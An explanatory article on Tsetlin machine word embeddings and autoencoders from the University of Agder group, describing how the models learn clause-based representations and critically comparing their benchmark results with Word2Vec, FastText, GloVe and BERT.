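# Tsetlin machine word embeddings and autoencoders by Granmo, Bhattarai and colleagues

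## Word embeddings, Tsetlin machines and the reason for combining them

A Tsetlin machine word embedding represents a word through logical rules about the other words that occur in the same texts. Each rule is a short combination such as "hot AND cup", and the embedding records which rules from a shared pool apply to the word. Conventional word embeddings are lists of a few hundred decimal numbers, and a person cannot tell what any one of those numbers means. Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues introduced the method in *Tsetlin Machine Embedding* (2023), a preprint from the University of Agder in Norway. Their model is an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its own input. It hides one word and predicts from the remaining words whether the hidden one was there. Three more versions followed, two in 2025 and one in May 2026.

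### Word embeddings

The simplest way to feed text to a learning program is a bag of words. Each word in the vocabulary has its own slot, which holds 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. This encoding discards word order and treats every word as unrelated to every other, so "film" is no closer to "movie" than to "salt".

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers or truth values, so that related words get similar lists. Programs learn embeddings from unlabelled text. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954, that words occurring in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup" and "hot", so a method that summarises each word's surroundings will give them similar lists.

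The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists (each the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that only direction affects the result. A cosine of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For lists of truth values, the cosine depends only on how many 1s each list has and how many positions have a 1 in both. If one word's list has 40 ones, another's has 10, and 8 positions have a 1 in both, the cosine is 8 / √(40 × 10), or 0.4.

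*Enhancing Interpretable Clauses Semantically using Pretrained Word Representation* (Yadav, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) reports cosines between 300-number GloVe vectors. The cosine is 0.858 for "film" and "movie" and 0.703 for "good" and "excellent", but it is slightly higher, 0.707, for "good" and "you". The cosine measures shared context, which only partly overlaps with shared meaning.

Three embedding methods come up repeatedly as comparisons. Word2Vec (2013) trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near which others, and uses the network's weights as the word vectors. GloVe (2014) counts how often each pair of words occurs together across a corpus and factorises the resulting table. FastText (2017) extends Word2Vec by building a word's vector from the character sequences in the word, so even an unseen word gets a vector.

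These are all static embeddings: a word has the same representation in every sentence, so "apple" gets the same list of numbers for the fruit and the company. ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, produce contextual embeddings, which vary with the sentence. ELMo computes them with recurrent neural networks, and BERT with the transformer, the architecture that large language models later adopted. The Tsetlin machine papers use all five as baselines, although none represents the state of language technology in 2026. The Tsetlin machine embeddings are also static.

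### The Tsetlin machine

In *The Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo (2018) described a classifier that takes true-or-false inputs and classifies them by a vote among many simple logical rules. Its smallest part is the Tsetlin automaton, a counter that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The counter holds a whole number from 1 to 2N. In Granmo's machine, the lower half of the range means "exclude" and the upper half means "include". A reward moves the counter away from the middle and a penalty moves it towards the middle. With N = 100, a counter at 100 needs one penalty to switch from "exclude" to "include", while a counter at 3 needs 98. The counter's position therefore carries more information than the decision alone, and two of the later embedding models use it.

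Each automaton controls whether one literal is included in a clause, a rule that joins its literals with AND. A literal is an input ("the word penicillin occurs") or its negation ("the word penicillin does not occur"), so each clause has two automata for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a clause has 10,000 automata, and it is short enough to read only if nearly all of them exclude their literals.

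Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2018), in *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, applied the machine to health records, among other texts. One of their illustrations is the clause

"rash" AND "reaction" AND "penicillin"

as a vote for the category Allergy. If all three words occur in a document, the clause is true and adds one vote. Half of the clauses count in favour of the category and half count against it, and the document gets the label Allergy when the votes in favour outnumber those against. If three clauses in favour and one against are true, the total is +2 and the label applies. Anyone who doubts the result can list the four clauses and read them. The same example exposes a weakness of the bag of words. A note that the patient has no rash and no reaction to penicillin contains the same three words, so the clause is true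 there as well, and clauses on the opposing side have to outvote it.

Negated literals can help with such distinctions. In *Interpretability in Word Sense Disambiguation using Tsetlin Machine*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2021) trained a machine to separate the senses of ambiguous words. They illustrate the company sense of "apple" with the clause "apple AND NOT orange AND NOT more". The "NOT more" is typical of the stray literals they report finding in clauses. To separate informative literals from accidental ones, they rank literals by how often they appear across clauses.

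In the basic machine, every clause has one vote. Phoulady, Granmo and colleagues (2019), in *The Weighted Tsetlin Machine*, observed that trained machines often contain several near-copies of the same clause, and gave each clause a weight so that one clause could replace several copies. On the board game Connect-4, the weighted version matched the ordinary machine's accuracy with one fiftieth of the clauses. These weights were real numbers. *A Regression Tsetlin Machine with Integer Weighted Clauses for Compact Pattern Representation* (2020) switched to whole numbers so that people could read a weight of 4 as four copies of the clause.

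Sharing clauses between outputs also made word embeddings practical. A standard machine with many outputs needs a separate set of clauses for each one, and an embedding model needs an output for every word in its vocabulary. *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing* (Glimsdal and Granmo, 2021) uses a single pool of clauses for all outputs. Each clause has one weight per output, and it votes for that output if the weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. A word's weights over the shared clauses can then serve as its embedding.

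### Borrowing word knowledge from GloVe

Agder researchers tried to use existing word embeddings before building their own. A Tsetlin machine that reads a bag of words learns which words are related only from its labelled training examples, whereas neural classifiers of the time started from pretrained Word2Vec or GloVe vectors. A Tsetlin machine cannot use those vectors directly because it accepts only true-or-false inputs. Yadav and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of converting each decimal number into a series of bits, because it can lose information and would replace readable inputs ("the word film occurs") with thousands of meaningless ones.

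Yadav and colleagues used GloVe vectors to enlarge the bag of words. For each word in a sentence, their program computes the cosine similarity between its vector and that of every word in the vocabulary. It then switches on the slots of the nearest neighbours, either a fixed number of them or all those above a cosine threshold. "Very good movie" and "excellent film, enjoyable" have no word in common, but after this step both can have "good", "excellent", "film" and "movie" switched on. A clause learned from one sentence can then apply to the other. They chose GloVe for its general applicability, though Word2Vec or FastText vectors would fit the same procedure.

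The gains depended on how many neighbours the program added. On R52, a collection of Reuters news stories in 52 categories, accuracy rose from 84.62% to 88.59% with two neighbours per word, but fell to 70.60% with four and 66.94% with nine. On short film reviews, nine neighbours worked best among the settings that added a fixed number, with 77.51% accuracy against 75.14% for the plain bag of words. Yadav and colleagues blame the failures on irrelevant words added along with the useful ones. This is plausible, since the neighbours of "good" included "you".

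They also argue that the clauses become easier to interpret, since one clause can cover "the cast is uniformly excellent and relaxed" and "the entire cast is extraordinarily good", where the plain machine used two. There is a price for that. Once "excellent" can switch on the slot for "good", the literal "good" no longer means that the word occurs in the text. It means that "good" or one of its GloVe neighbours occurs, and the reason for treating two words as neighbours lies in 300 unreadable numbers. The classifier is made of rules, but the embedding behind it remains the conventional kind. (GloVe's factorisation is not strictly a neural network, though the Agder papers class it with neural embeddings, and its vectors are just as opaque.)

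Yadav continued this line of work with Gao and colleagues (2026). *Clusters are All You Need* argues that static vectors such as GloVe miss contextual meaning, and uses BERT instead. The method sorts unlabelled news articles into 200 clusters by their BERT embeddings, trains a Tsetlin machine without negated literals to recognise the clusters, and extracts the words whose automata are deepest in the "include" half. These words are then added to the bag of words for an ordinary Tsetlin machine. On the AG-News topic benchmark, this raised accuracy to 94.80%, from 88.34% for the plain machine and 90.12% with GloVe neighbours; the larger BERT model reached 95.71%. Gao and colleagues describe the transfer as working without embeddings, in the sense that the final classifier receives only words, although the clustering still relies on a neural network.

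### Defining a word by other words

The 2023 autoencoder removes the borrowed vectors and learns the relations between words as rules from the start. Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues (2024), in *Tsetlin Machine Embedding*, the conference version of the preprint, motivate this with the word "queen". Word2Vec typically represents it with 300 floating-point numbers, whereas a dictionary defines it in a handful of words, beginning "the female ruler of an independent state". They conclude that embeddings would be better made from words than from arbitrary numbers, and that a few defining words could also cover a word's several meanings. For example, "one", "hot", "cup", "table" and "black" can represent "coffee". In a typical configuration the embedding has 500 truth values, each the output of one clause, and fewer than a tenth of the clauses connect to any given word.

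The argument combines two separate complaints, one about computing resources and one about how hard embeddings are to interpret. 500 truth values fit in 500 bits, while 300 numbers at the common 32-bit precision take 9,600. This saves memory for each word, although a user who wants to read the embedding must also store the clauses. The saving is little indication of how much computation training requires. The 2024 version also describes the logical embedding as energy efficient, but it cites other research on Tsetlin machines for this and reports no energy measurement for the embedding itself.

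The case for legibility is stronger, although comparing the clauses to a dictionary is generous. A dictionary defines a word, while the clauses list words that tend to appear in the same text. For "coffee", "hot" and "cup" fit "tea" equally well, and "one" and "table" would help nobody guess the word. Still, a reader can judge whether "hot AND cup" belongs with "coffee", but can't do the same with the 117th number in a Word2Vec vector. Yadav and colleagues had already raised this problem in the 2021 word-sense paper, writing that existing vector embeddings "can hardly be claimed to be human interpretable".

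### Sparse embeddings as a rival approach

Other researchers had worked on the same problem starting from conventional embeddings. They converted trained dense vectors into longer ones with mostly zero entries, so that each position might represent one recognisable theme.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, did this with a method that the later literature abbreviates to SPOWV. Given the dense vectors X, it searches for a set of basic patterns D and new vectors A that minimise

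‖X − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The first term requires that the patterns, combined according to A, reproduce the original vectors. The second penalises the entries of A and drives most of them to exactly zero, and the third keeps the patterns from growing large. The method turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zero. A variant forbids negative values and then changes every non-zero entry to 1. The result is much like a Tsetlin machine embedding, in that both are long lists of truth values, most of them false.

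Faruqui and colleagues tested how legible the vectors were to people. Judges saw five words at a time and had to pick out the intruder. Four of the words scored highest on one position of the vector, and the intruder scored low on it. In the set "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder was "identity". Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original dense vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

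In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used a neural autoencoder to turn Word2Vec or GloVe vectors into sparse vectors. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes SPINE's training objective as a weighted sum of three terms. One measures how well the network reconstructs the original vector. The other two enforce sparsity by limiting the average activity of each position and pushing individual values towards 0 or 1. Subramanian and colleagues also ran a larger intruder test with crowdsourced judges.

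Bhattarai and colleagues say that SPOWV and SPINE cannot distinguish a word's context-dependent meanings, and they leave both methods out of their experiments. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a sparse vector can be active at one position for each sense, and a Tsetlin machine embedding also gives a word one row for all its senses. A firmer difference is how each position gets its description. For a sparse vector, a person has to infer the description from the words that score highest at that position. In one example from Faruqui and colleagues, these are "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief", which presumably means injury or medicine. In a Tsetlin machine embedding, each position is a clause, so its description is the rule that the machine applies.

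## How the autoencoders build a word representation

The original Tsetlin machine autoencoder (TM-AE) builds on the coalesced Tsetlin machine and its shared pool of clauses. In 2021, Glimsdal and Granmo had already suggested using shared clauses for auto-encoding. Each position in a TM-AE embedding holds the word's weight for one clause. The two-phase TM-AE keeps this structure but changes the training data. In Omni TM-AE and FastOmniTMAE embeddings, each position instead stands for a word in the vocabulary.

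### Predicting a hidden word

TM-AE represents each document as a bag of words, so "The actor was brilliant" becomes {actor, brilliant, the, was}. Each vocabulary word is both an input and an output to predict. The clauses join inputs with AND, but they never include negated inputs, which an ordinary Tsetlin machine allows. Each clause has an integer weight for every word.

Bhattarai and colleagues illustrate the prediction with a vocabulary of three words and a pool of two clauses, which have these weights:

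| Word to predict | "brilliant AND actor" | "actor AND awful" |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant | +4 | −5 |
| actor | +1 | +2 |
| awful | −7 | +6 |

Before predicting "brilliant", the program masks the word by setting its input to 1, whatever the text contains. A 1 has no effect on an AND, so the clause "brilliant AND actor" now depends only on "actor". Setting the input to 0 would make the clause false for every text. The program then adds up the weights of the true clauses and predicts that "brilliant" is present if the total is zero or more.

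For the text "brilliant actor", only the first clause is true, so the total is 4 and the prediction is correctly "present". For "awful actor", both clauses are true, so the total is 4 − 5 = −1 and the prediction is correctly "absent". The same clauses work for the other words. For example, the total for "awful" is −7 + 6 = −1 for the text "brilliant actor" and 6 for "awful actor".

Negative weights are essential here because no clause can contain "NOT awful". The model can record that "awful" counts against "brilliant" only through a clause with a negative weight. The toy model would still go wrong on a text with neither "actor" nor "awful", because no clause is true, so the total is 0 and the model always predicts that "brilliant" is present.

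### How the clauses and weights change

Training aims for more than the right sign. The vote total should reach the margin T when the hidden word is present and −T when it is absent. The program limits the total v to the range from −T to T and computes an error, which is T − v for a present word and T + v for an absent one. Each clause then has this chance of an update:

p = error / 2T

With T = 10, the text "brilliant actor" has an error of 10 − 4 = 6, which gives each clause a 30% chance of being updated. "Awful actor" has an error of 10 − 1 = 9 and a chance of 45%. If the total for a present word reached 10, no clause would be updated on that example, and at −10 every clause would be. Because all clauses share this probability, they stop changing on examples that already have enough votes. Glimsdal and Granmo explain that this leads clauses to specialise in different parts of the training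 data.

Each clause has a counter (a Tsetlin automaton) for every input. Bhattarai and colleagues use four positions in their illustration: at 1 or 2 the clause leaves the word out, and at 3 or 4 it includes the word. Suppose that "brilliant AND actor" has "actor" at 3 and "awful" at 2, and that the hidden word is "brilliant". The clause has a positive weight for "brilliant", so it can receive three kinds of feedback:

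- Recognize (Type Ia) applies when the hidden word is present and the clause is true, as for "brilliant actor". Words in the text move up one position, which takes "actor" to 4. Absent words move down with probability 1/s, so "awful" may drop to 1. The weight rises from 4 to 5.
- Erase (Type Ib) applies when the hidden word is present and the clause is false, as for the text "brilliant" alone. Every word moves down with probability 1/s. If "actor" drops to 2, it leaves the clause, which can then match more texts.
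- Reject (Type II) applies when the hidden word is absent and the clause is true, as for the text "actor" alone. Absent words that the clause leaves out move up. "Awful" rises to 3, and the clause becomes "brilliant AND actor AND awful", which is false for this text. The weight falls from 4 to 3.

If the hidden word is absent and the clause is false, nothing changes. The counter for "brilliant" stays fixed throughout because its input no longer reflects the text. The experiments used s = 5, so a word that could move down had a one-in-five chance of doing so. Upward moves under Recognize always happen, whereas Granmo's original rule gave them a probability of (s − 1)/s, or 80% at this setting.

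For a clause with a negative weight, the program swaps "present" and "absent" and reverses the weight changes. Repeated rejection can push a positive weight below zero. The clause then starts to learn contexts in which the word does not occur.

### Merging documents into one example

A single document makes a poor training example, because it contains few of the context words characteristic of the hidden word. TM-AE therefore merges 25 documents into each example. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program goes through the vocabulary and builds one example per word. It randomly chooses whether the example is positive or negative, so that even a rare word is present in about half of its own examples. For a positive example it draws 25 documents that contain the word, and for a negative example 25 that don't. The input is the union of their words.

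Bhattarai and colleagues explain that merging makes rare context words more frequent and so easier to pick up. Suppose (with invented figures) that "espresso" occurs in 4% of the documents that contain "coffee" and in 0.2% of the others. It then appears in about 64% of the positive merged examples for "coffee" and 5% of the negative ones. However, a word that occurs in a fifth of all documents appears in more than 99% of merged examples of either kind, so it no longer helps distinguish positive from negative examples.

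The clause "hot AND cup" is true of a merged example even if "hot" comes from one document and "cup" from another. The words in a clause with a high weight for "coffee" may therefore never occur together in a single document.

### From weights to embeddings

The table of weights yields two embeddings. The weighted embedding, E, sets negative weights to 0 and caps the others at T. The true-or-false embedding, B, has a 1 for each positive weight and a 0 for the rest. For the three-word vocabulary they are:

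| Word | E | B |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| actor | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| awful | (0, 6) | (0, 1) |

In E, the cosine between "actor" and "awful" is 0.89, but the cosine between "actor" and "brilliant" is only 0.45. In B, both cosines are 0.71 because B ignores the size of the weights. "Brilliant" and "awful" have a cosine of 0 in both E and B because no clause supports both words. The embeddings leave out the weights −5 and −7, which are the model's only record that each of these two words is evidence against the other.

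The experiments used T = 1,200 and a pool of 600 clauses, of which at most 60 connected to any one word.

### Training each word alone

A row of weights is meaningful only together with its clauses. If position 17 stands for "hot AND cup" in one training run, it will stand for some other clause in the next, so rows from different runs are not comparable. Word2Vec has the same restriction, but in practice it trains the whole vocabulary in one run. Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-phase Word Embedding Using Conjunctive Propositional Clauses*, found that TM-AE was slow even for a hundred words and that adding or replacing a single word meant retraining the entire set.

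Ahmed Kadhim, the University of Agder researcher who led all three later versions, had started to change the clauses in *Exploring State Space and Reasoning by Elimination in Tsetlin Machines* (2024). That paper restored negated literals, so that a clause could also describe a word by the words that do not appear with it, and examined the counters of literals that the clauses leave out. Later models used both ideas.

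In its first phase, the two-phase TM-AE trains each vocabulary word separately. The input now has two slots per word, one for its presence and one for its absence. For example, if the vocabulary has eight words and two documents together contain words 2, 3, 4 and 6, the first half of the input is 01110100 and the second half is 10001011. The program stores a separate set of clauses for each word. One of the 1,600 clauses for "car" was "driver AND road". If new texts change how people use a word, the program can retrain that word without retraining the others.

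The stored clauses still do not make words comparable, since each word has its own set. The second phase therefore trains a shared pool for a chosen list of words, with the stored clauses taking the place of documents. To build a positive example for a word, the program:

1. draws a sample of the word's clauses with positive weights;
2. looks up each literal in those clauses and draws a sample of that literal's own positive clauses;
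3. switches on the inputs for all the literals it has collected.

For a negative example, the program uses clauses with negative weights. Kadhim and colleagues give the clause "road AND safe" for the word "drive". The program looks up "road", whose clauses include "vehicle AND smooth" and "driver AND traffic", and switches on "vehicle", "smooth", "driver" and "traffic". "Smooth" can therefore help to define "drive" even though it appears in none of the first-phase clauses for "drive".

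According to Kadhim and colleagues, the output for "drive" might include "vehicle AND (license OR smooth)". This expression makes sense as a summary of two clauses, "vehicle AND license" and "vehicle AND smooth", because a single clause joins its terms only with AND.

This design only partly solves the problem, because the first phase can be reused but a new list of words still needs a new second phase. The first phase also takes far more work than the original training, with 50,000 examples per word in the main experiment compared with 2,000 before.

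### Reading the counters directly

*Omni TM-AE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) removed the second phase by changing what the embedding contains. The model still trains each word separately, on merged documents and with negated literals. It then takes the embedding from the counters inside the clauses, including those for literals that the clauses leave out.

Their motivating example is a clause for "happy". Each literal has a counter with 256 states and joins the clause when its counter is above state 128. Only "fox" was above this threshold, so the clause alone defines "happy" by the word "fox". Words such as "sad", "angry" and "rich" had also reached distinctive states below the threshold, but the earlier models would have discarded them.

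The embedding has one entry for each vocabulary word xᵢ. The program takes the clauses with positive weights for the target word and computes

vᵢ = Σ (state of xᵢ − state of NOT xᵢ)

eᵢ = ⌊vᵢ / t⌋

The sum is over those clauses, t is the number of them, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If there are no positive clauses, the entry is 0. The invented example below is for the target word "coffee", with two positive clauses and a vocabulary of three context words. Each cell gives the state of the word, then the state of its negation.

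| Context word | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | vᵢ | eᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 90, 40 | 60, 51 | 50 + 9 = 59 | 29 |
| hot | 70, 52 | 81, 60 | 18 + 21 = 39 | 19 |
| salt | 12, 130 | 10, 121 | −118 − 111 = −229 | −115 |

The embedding of "coffee" is (29, 19, −115). Only one counter in the table is above 128, so the first clause is "NOT salt" and the second is empty. The preference for "cup" and "hot" appears only in the counters.

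Each position in an embedding refers to the same vocabulary word for every target word, so separately trained embeddings can be compared without further training. Adding a target word therefore takes one training run, as long as the vocabulary of context words stays the same.

Negated literals matter more as the vocabulary grows. With 40,000 words, any merged example lacks most of the vocabulary. Kadhim and colleagues found that the counters for the words themselves were concentrated in the lowest states, between 0 and 25, while the counters for their negations spread over a much wider range. Most entries of an embedding should therefore be negative, and the embeddings of two words should differ mainly in how far below zero each entry lies.

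With the settings used in the experiments, the counters behave much like a co-occurrence count. Because s = 1, every possible downward move happens. When a context word is present, Recognize feedback raises its counter and lowers the counter for its negation, so the difference between them grows by two. When the word is absent, the difference shrinks by two. Erase feedback lowers both counters equally. Reject feedback, which comes from negative examples, shifts the difference by one in the opposite direction from Recognize for literals outside the clause. Except where a counter reaches its upper or lower limit, the difference roughly measures how much more often a context word appears with the target word than without it. The clauses determine which examples are counted. GloVe starts from similar counts but compresses them.

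Omni TM-AE reverses the memory saving that Bhattarai and colleagues had claimed. Each entry in an embedding can be any whole number from −255 to 255, which takes 9 bits. For a vocabulary of 40,000 words, one embedding therefore takes 360,000 bits, compared with 9,600 for a Word2Vec vector and 600 for a row of B. Training needs even more memory. With 32 clauses, 80,000 literals and 8 bits per counter, the counters for one target word occupy about 2.6 megabytes.

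### Dropping the shared vote

Omni TM-AE still computes the shared vote total before it updates any clause, so every clause has to wait until the program has evaluated all the others. Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *FastOmniTMAE*, removed this wait. Each clause now gets an update probability from its own weighted vote, rⱼ, which is its weight if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, again limited to the range from −T to T:

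pⱼ = (T − rⱼ) / 2T if the target word is present

pⱼ = (T + rⱼ) / 2T if it is absent

Suppose the word is present, T is 1,000, and three true clauses have weights of 300, 200 and 100. Omni TM-AE uses their total weight of 600, which gives each clause a 20% chance of an update. FastOmniTMAE uses each clause's own weight, so the chances are 35%, 40% and 45%, and the program can compute them in parallel. Both methods use the same three kinds of feedback. FastOmniTMAE's published procedure applies them only to clauses whose weight is zero or more, which suits the embedding because it ignores negative clauses.

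Kadhim and colleagues argue that the shared total mainly slowed changes to the clauses. In Omni TM-AE, the share of clauses that change starts at about half and falls towards zero during training, but this fall is a poor indicator of embedding quality. On the IMDb film reviews, the embeddings stayed weak even after the clauses had largely stopped changing, because the texts offered too little context. The weights also kept their signs during training, so they mostly affected how often clauses changed.

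In FastOmniTMAE, T does little to slow weight updates. The similarity experiments use T = 20,000 and 8,000 examples per word, about half of them positive. A weight can rise by at most one per positive example, so it cannot get far beyond 4,000, and the update probability stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 throughout training.

The shared total also steered clauses towards different examples, as Glimsdal and Granmo described. Without it, nothing discourages several clauses from learning the same pattern. In the original TM-AE, these duplicates would waste positions in the embedding, since each position is a clause. Near-copies do less harm in an Omni embedding because it averages over the clauses.

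## Benchmark results against Word2Vec, FastText, GloVe and BERT

On most published tests, Tsetlin machine embeddings score close to Word2Vec, FastText and GloVe, but usually below the best of them. The comparison with BERT uses a single kind of test, in which the embeddings only choose replacement words for film reviews. Training time has been a bigger obstacle than accuracy, and the two-phase version took six months to train.

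### Word similarity in the original paper

Word-similarity tests measure whether a model ranks pairs of words as people do. People rate each pair, the program computes the cosine between the two embeddings, and the Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. If a model puts four pairs in the right order except for swapping the middle two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

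Bhattarai and colleagues trained TM-AE and three baselines on One Billion Word, a corpus of English news text, and ran six similarity tests. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Test | Word2Vec | FastText | GloVe | TM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| MEN | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| MTurk-287 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
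| MTurk-771 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| RG-65 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

TM-AE has the lowest average. It did best on RG-65, where only GloVe scored higher, and worst on SimLex-999. SimLex-999 measures how similar two words are in meaning, while MEN measures how related they are. "Coffee" and "cup" are closely related but do not mean similar things. TM-AE probably captures this distinction poorly because its merged documents mainly show which words share a topic, whereas the Word2Vec baseline used only the five words on either side of each word.

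The three later papers leave out SimLex-999. Without it, the original averages would be 0.59 for TM-AE, 0.60 for FastText, 0.63 for GloVe and 0.64 for Word2Vec.

Bhattarai and colleagues also report a cosine score, which they consider more robust. It treats the human ratings in a test as one long list and the model's similarities as another, and takes the cosine between the two lists. Because the entries are mostly positive, the result is high even if the order is wrong. Suppose that people rate four pairs 9, 7, 5 and 3:

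| Model's similarities | Cosine score | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.94 | undefined |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.76 | −1 |

TM-AE's average cosine score of 0.89, against 0.85 for Word2Vec, is little evidence of better embeddings, because a model that cannot tell the pairs apart scores 0.94 and one that reverses their order still scores 0.76. By this measure, TM-AE beats Word2Vec on five of the six tests but FastText on only two, although Bhattarai and colleagues write that it beats both on most tests. In Kadhim and colleagues' later tests, the two-phase TM-AE had the highest average cosine score, 0.93, but the lowest average Spearman correlation, 0.41.

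The baselines are weaker than the vectors that anyone can download. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) lists SimLex-999 scores of 0.45 for Word2Vec, 0.43 to 0.46 for FastText and 0.39 to 0.40 for most GloVe vectors, all trained on much larger corpora. GloVe vectors trained on Twitter scored only 0.15, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. Training every model on the same corpus is a fair way to compare learning methods, but it understates the scores that users of the older methods can get.

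### Text classification with the original embeddings

Similarity scores are a poor guide to how useful an embedding is. Bhattarai and colleagues cite research that found little or even negative correlation between the two. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) found a similar mismatch when they retrained GloVe on newer text for *A New Pair of GloVes*. Their 50-number vectors scored slightly lower on MEN than the 2014 originals (0.637 against 0.652) but were better for recognising names in recent world news, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.6 against 82.1.

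Bhattarai and colleagues therefore also tested TM-AE on six classification tasks. They used the true-or-false embedding, B, as input to a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a text in both directions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | GloVe | TM-AE | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| R8 (news topics) | 96.31 | 96.10 | 97.80 |
| R52 (news topics) | 90.34 | 91.23 | 94.23 |
| TREC (question types) | 95.20 | 96.40 | 96.80 |
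| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 86.20 | 85.80 | 86.70 |
| SST-2 (sentiment, two grades) | 76.38 | 75.61 | 79.30 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 47.47 | 47.80 | 49.75 |

Granmo, Bhattarai and colleagues write in their abstract that the embedding outperforms GloVe on six classification tasks. The pure TM-AE embedding does so on only three of them, R52, TREC and SST-5. The hybrid embedding has higher accuracy than GloVe on all six, but it uses GloVe vectors for about 20% of its words. It also scores lower than GloVe on SST-5 in macro F1, which gives every category equal weight (0.44 against 0.46).

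The training data favoured GloVe. Its pretrained vectors came from six billion words of Wikipedia and news, while TM-AE learned from One Billion Word, which lacked about 20% of the vocabulary for these tasks. The pure version of TM-AE gave the missing words random vectors, while the hybrid used GloVe vectors for them. Near-parity with GloVe is a respectable result for TM-AE given this disadvantage. However, Bhattarai and colleagues did not run the obvious control, a GloVe model trained on One Billion Word with the same gaps, so their results cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the corpus.

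The margins are also small. The pure version ranges from 0.77 points behind GloVe to 1.20 points ahead, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. TREC has 500 test questions, so the largest lead amounts to six questions. The BiLSTM learns from labelled examples and can make up for some weaknesses in the embedding. It is also an opaque neural network on top of the readable clauses.

In the Omni TM-AE paper, Kadhim and colleagues state that the original model "failed to generalize across other tasks such as classification and clustering". The six results above contradict this for classification. Bhattarai and colleagues had also clustered single words by their embeddings and compared the clusters with known categories. They measured purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. TM-AE averaged 0.53, compared with 0.54 for FastText and GloVe and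 0.59 for Word2Vec. Kadhim and colleagues' criticism is justified only as far as it concerns the resources needed for training.

### Similarity and clustering in the later versions

The later papers used One Billion Word again, with four similarity tests for the two-phase model and five for the others. The average Spearman correlations were:

| Model | Two-phase paper | Omni paper | FastOmniTMAE paper |
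|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.542 |
| FastText | 0.47 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| GloVe | – | 0.512 | 0.518 |
| TM-AE | 0.50 | – | – |
| Two-phase TM-AE | 0.41 | – | – |
| Omni TM-AE | – | 0.546 | 0.543 |
| FastOmniTMAE | – | – | 0.537 |

The two-phase model scored below TM-AE on three of its four tests. Kadhim and colleagues suggest that TM-AE benefits from training on all of a test's words together, because it can look for what they have in common. In the two-phase model, the second phase can't recover anything the first missed.

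Omni TM-AE's average score is within 0.004 of FastText's, but this depends on RG-65, the smallest test. The average gives RG-65's 65 pairs the same weight as the 3,000 pairs in MEN. Omni TM-AE scored 0.644 on RG-65, compared with 0.544 for Word2Vec and 0.502 for FastText. Without RG-65, its average drops to 0.522, while Word2Vec stays at 0.545 and FastText rises to 0.562. FastOmniTMAE drops to 0.508, slightly below GloVe. RG-65 scores are also imprecise because the test has so few pairs. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.644 runs from about 0.47 to 0.77. MEN provides better evidence for Omni TM-AE, which came first on that test with 0.597, against 0.580 for FastText.

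RG-65 scores for the same model also differ widely from paper to paper:

| Model | Original | Two-phase paper | Omni paper | FastOmniTMAE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| FastText | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | 0.78 | – | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TM-AE | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 | – |
| Omni TM-AE | – | – | 0.64 | 0.63 |

All the papers used the same corpus. Some baseline settings changed, such as GloVe's context window shrinking from ten words to five, but this cannot explain the fall in TM-AE's own score. Scores can be safely compared only within one paper. TM-AE beat Word2Vec in the first two papers and lost to it in the third. Kadhim and colleagues emphasize how much higher Omni TM-AE scores than TM-AE on RG-65, but they compare it with their own rerun of TM-AE. TM-AE's original score of 0.75 is higher than any later Tsetlin machine score on this test.

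They also used the embeddings to cluster documents from five labelled collections. Normalised mutual information measures how much information a document's cluster gives about its label. Omni TM-AE averaged 0.370, close to GloVe at 0.369, but Word2Vec averaged 0.388 and beat Omni TM-AE on all five collections. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters and labels agree on which pairs of documents belong together, corrected for chance. Omni TM-AE had the highest average, 0.157 against 0.154 for Word2Vec, but this lead comes entirely from AG News. Word2Vec has a slightly higher average on the other four collections.

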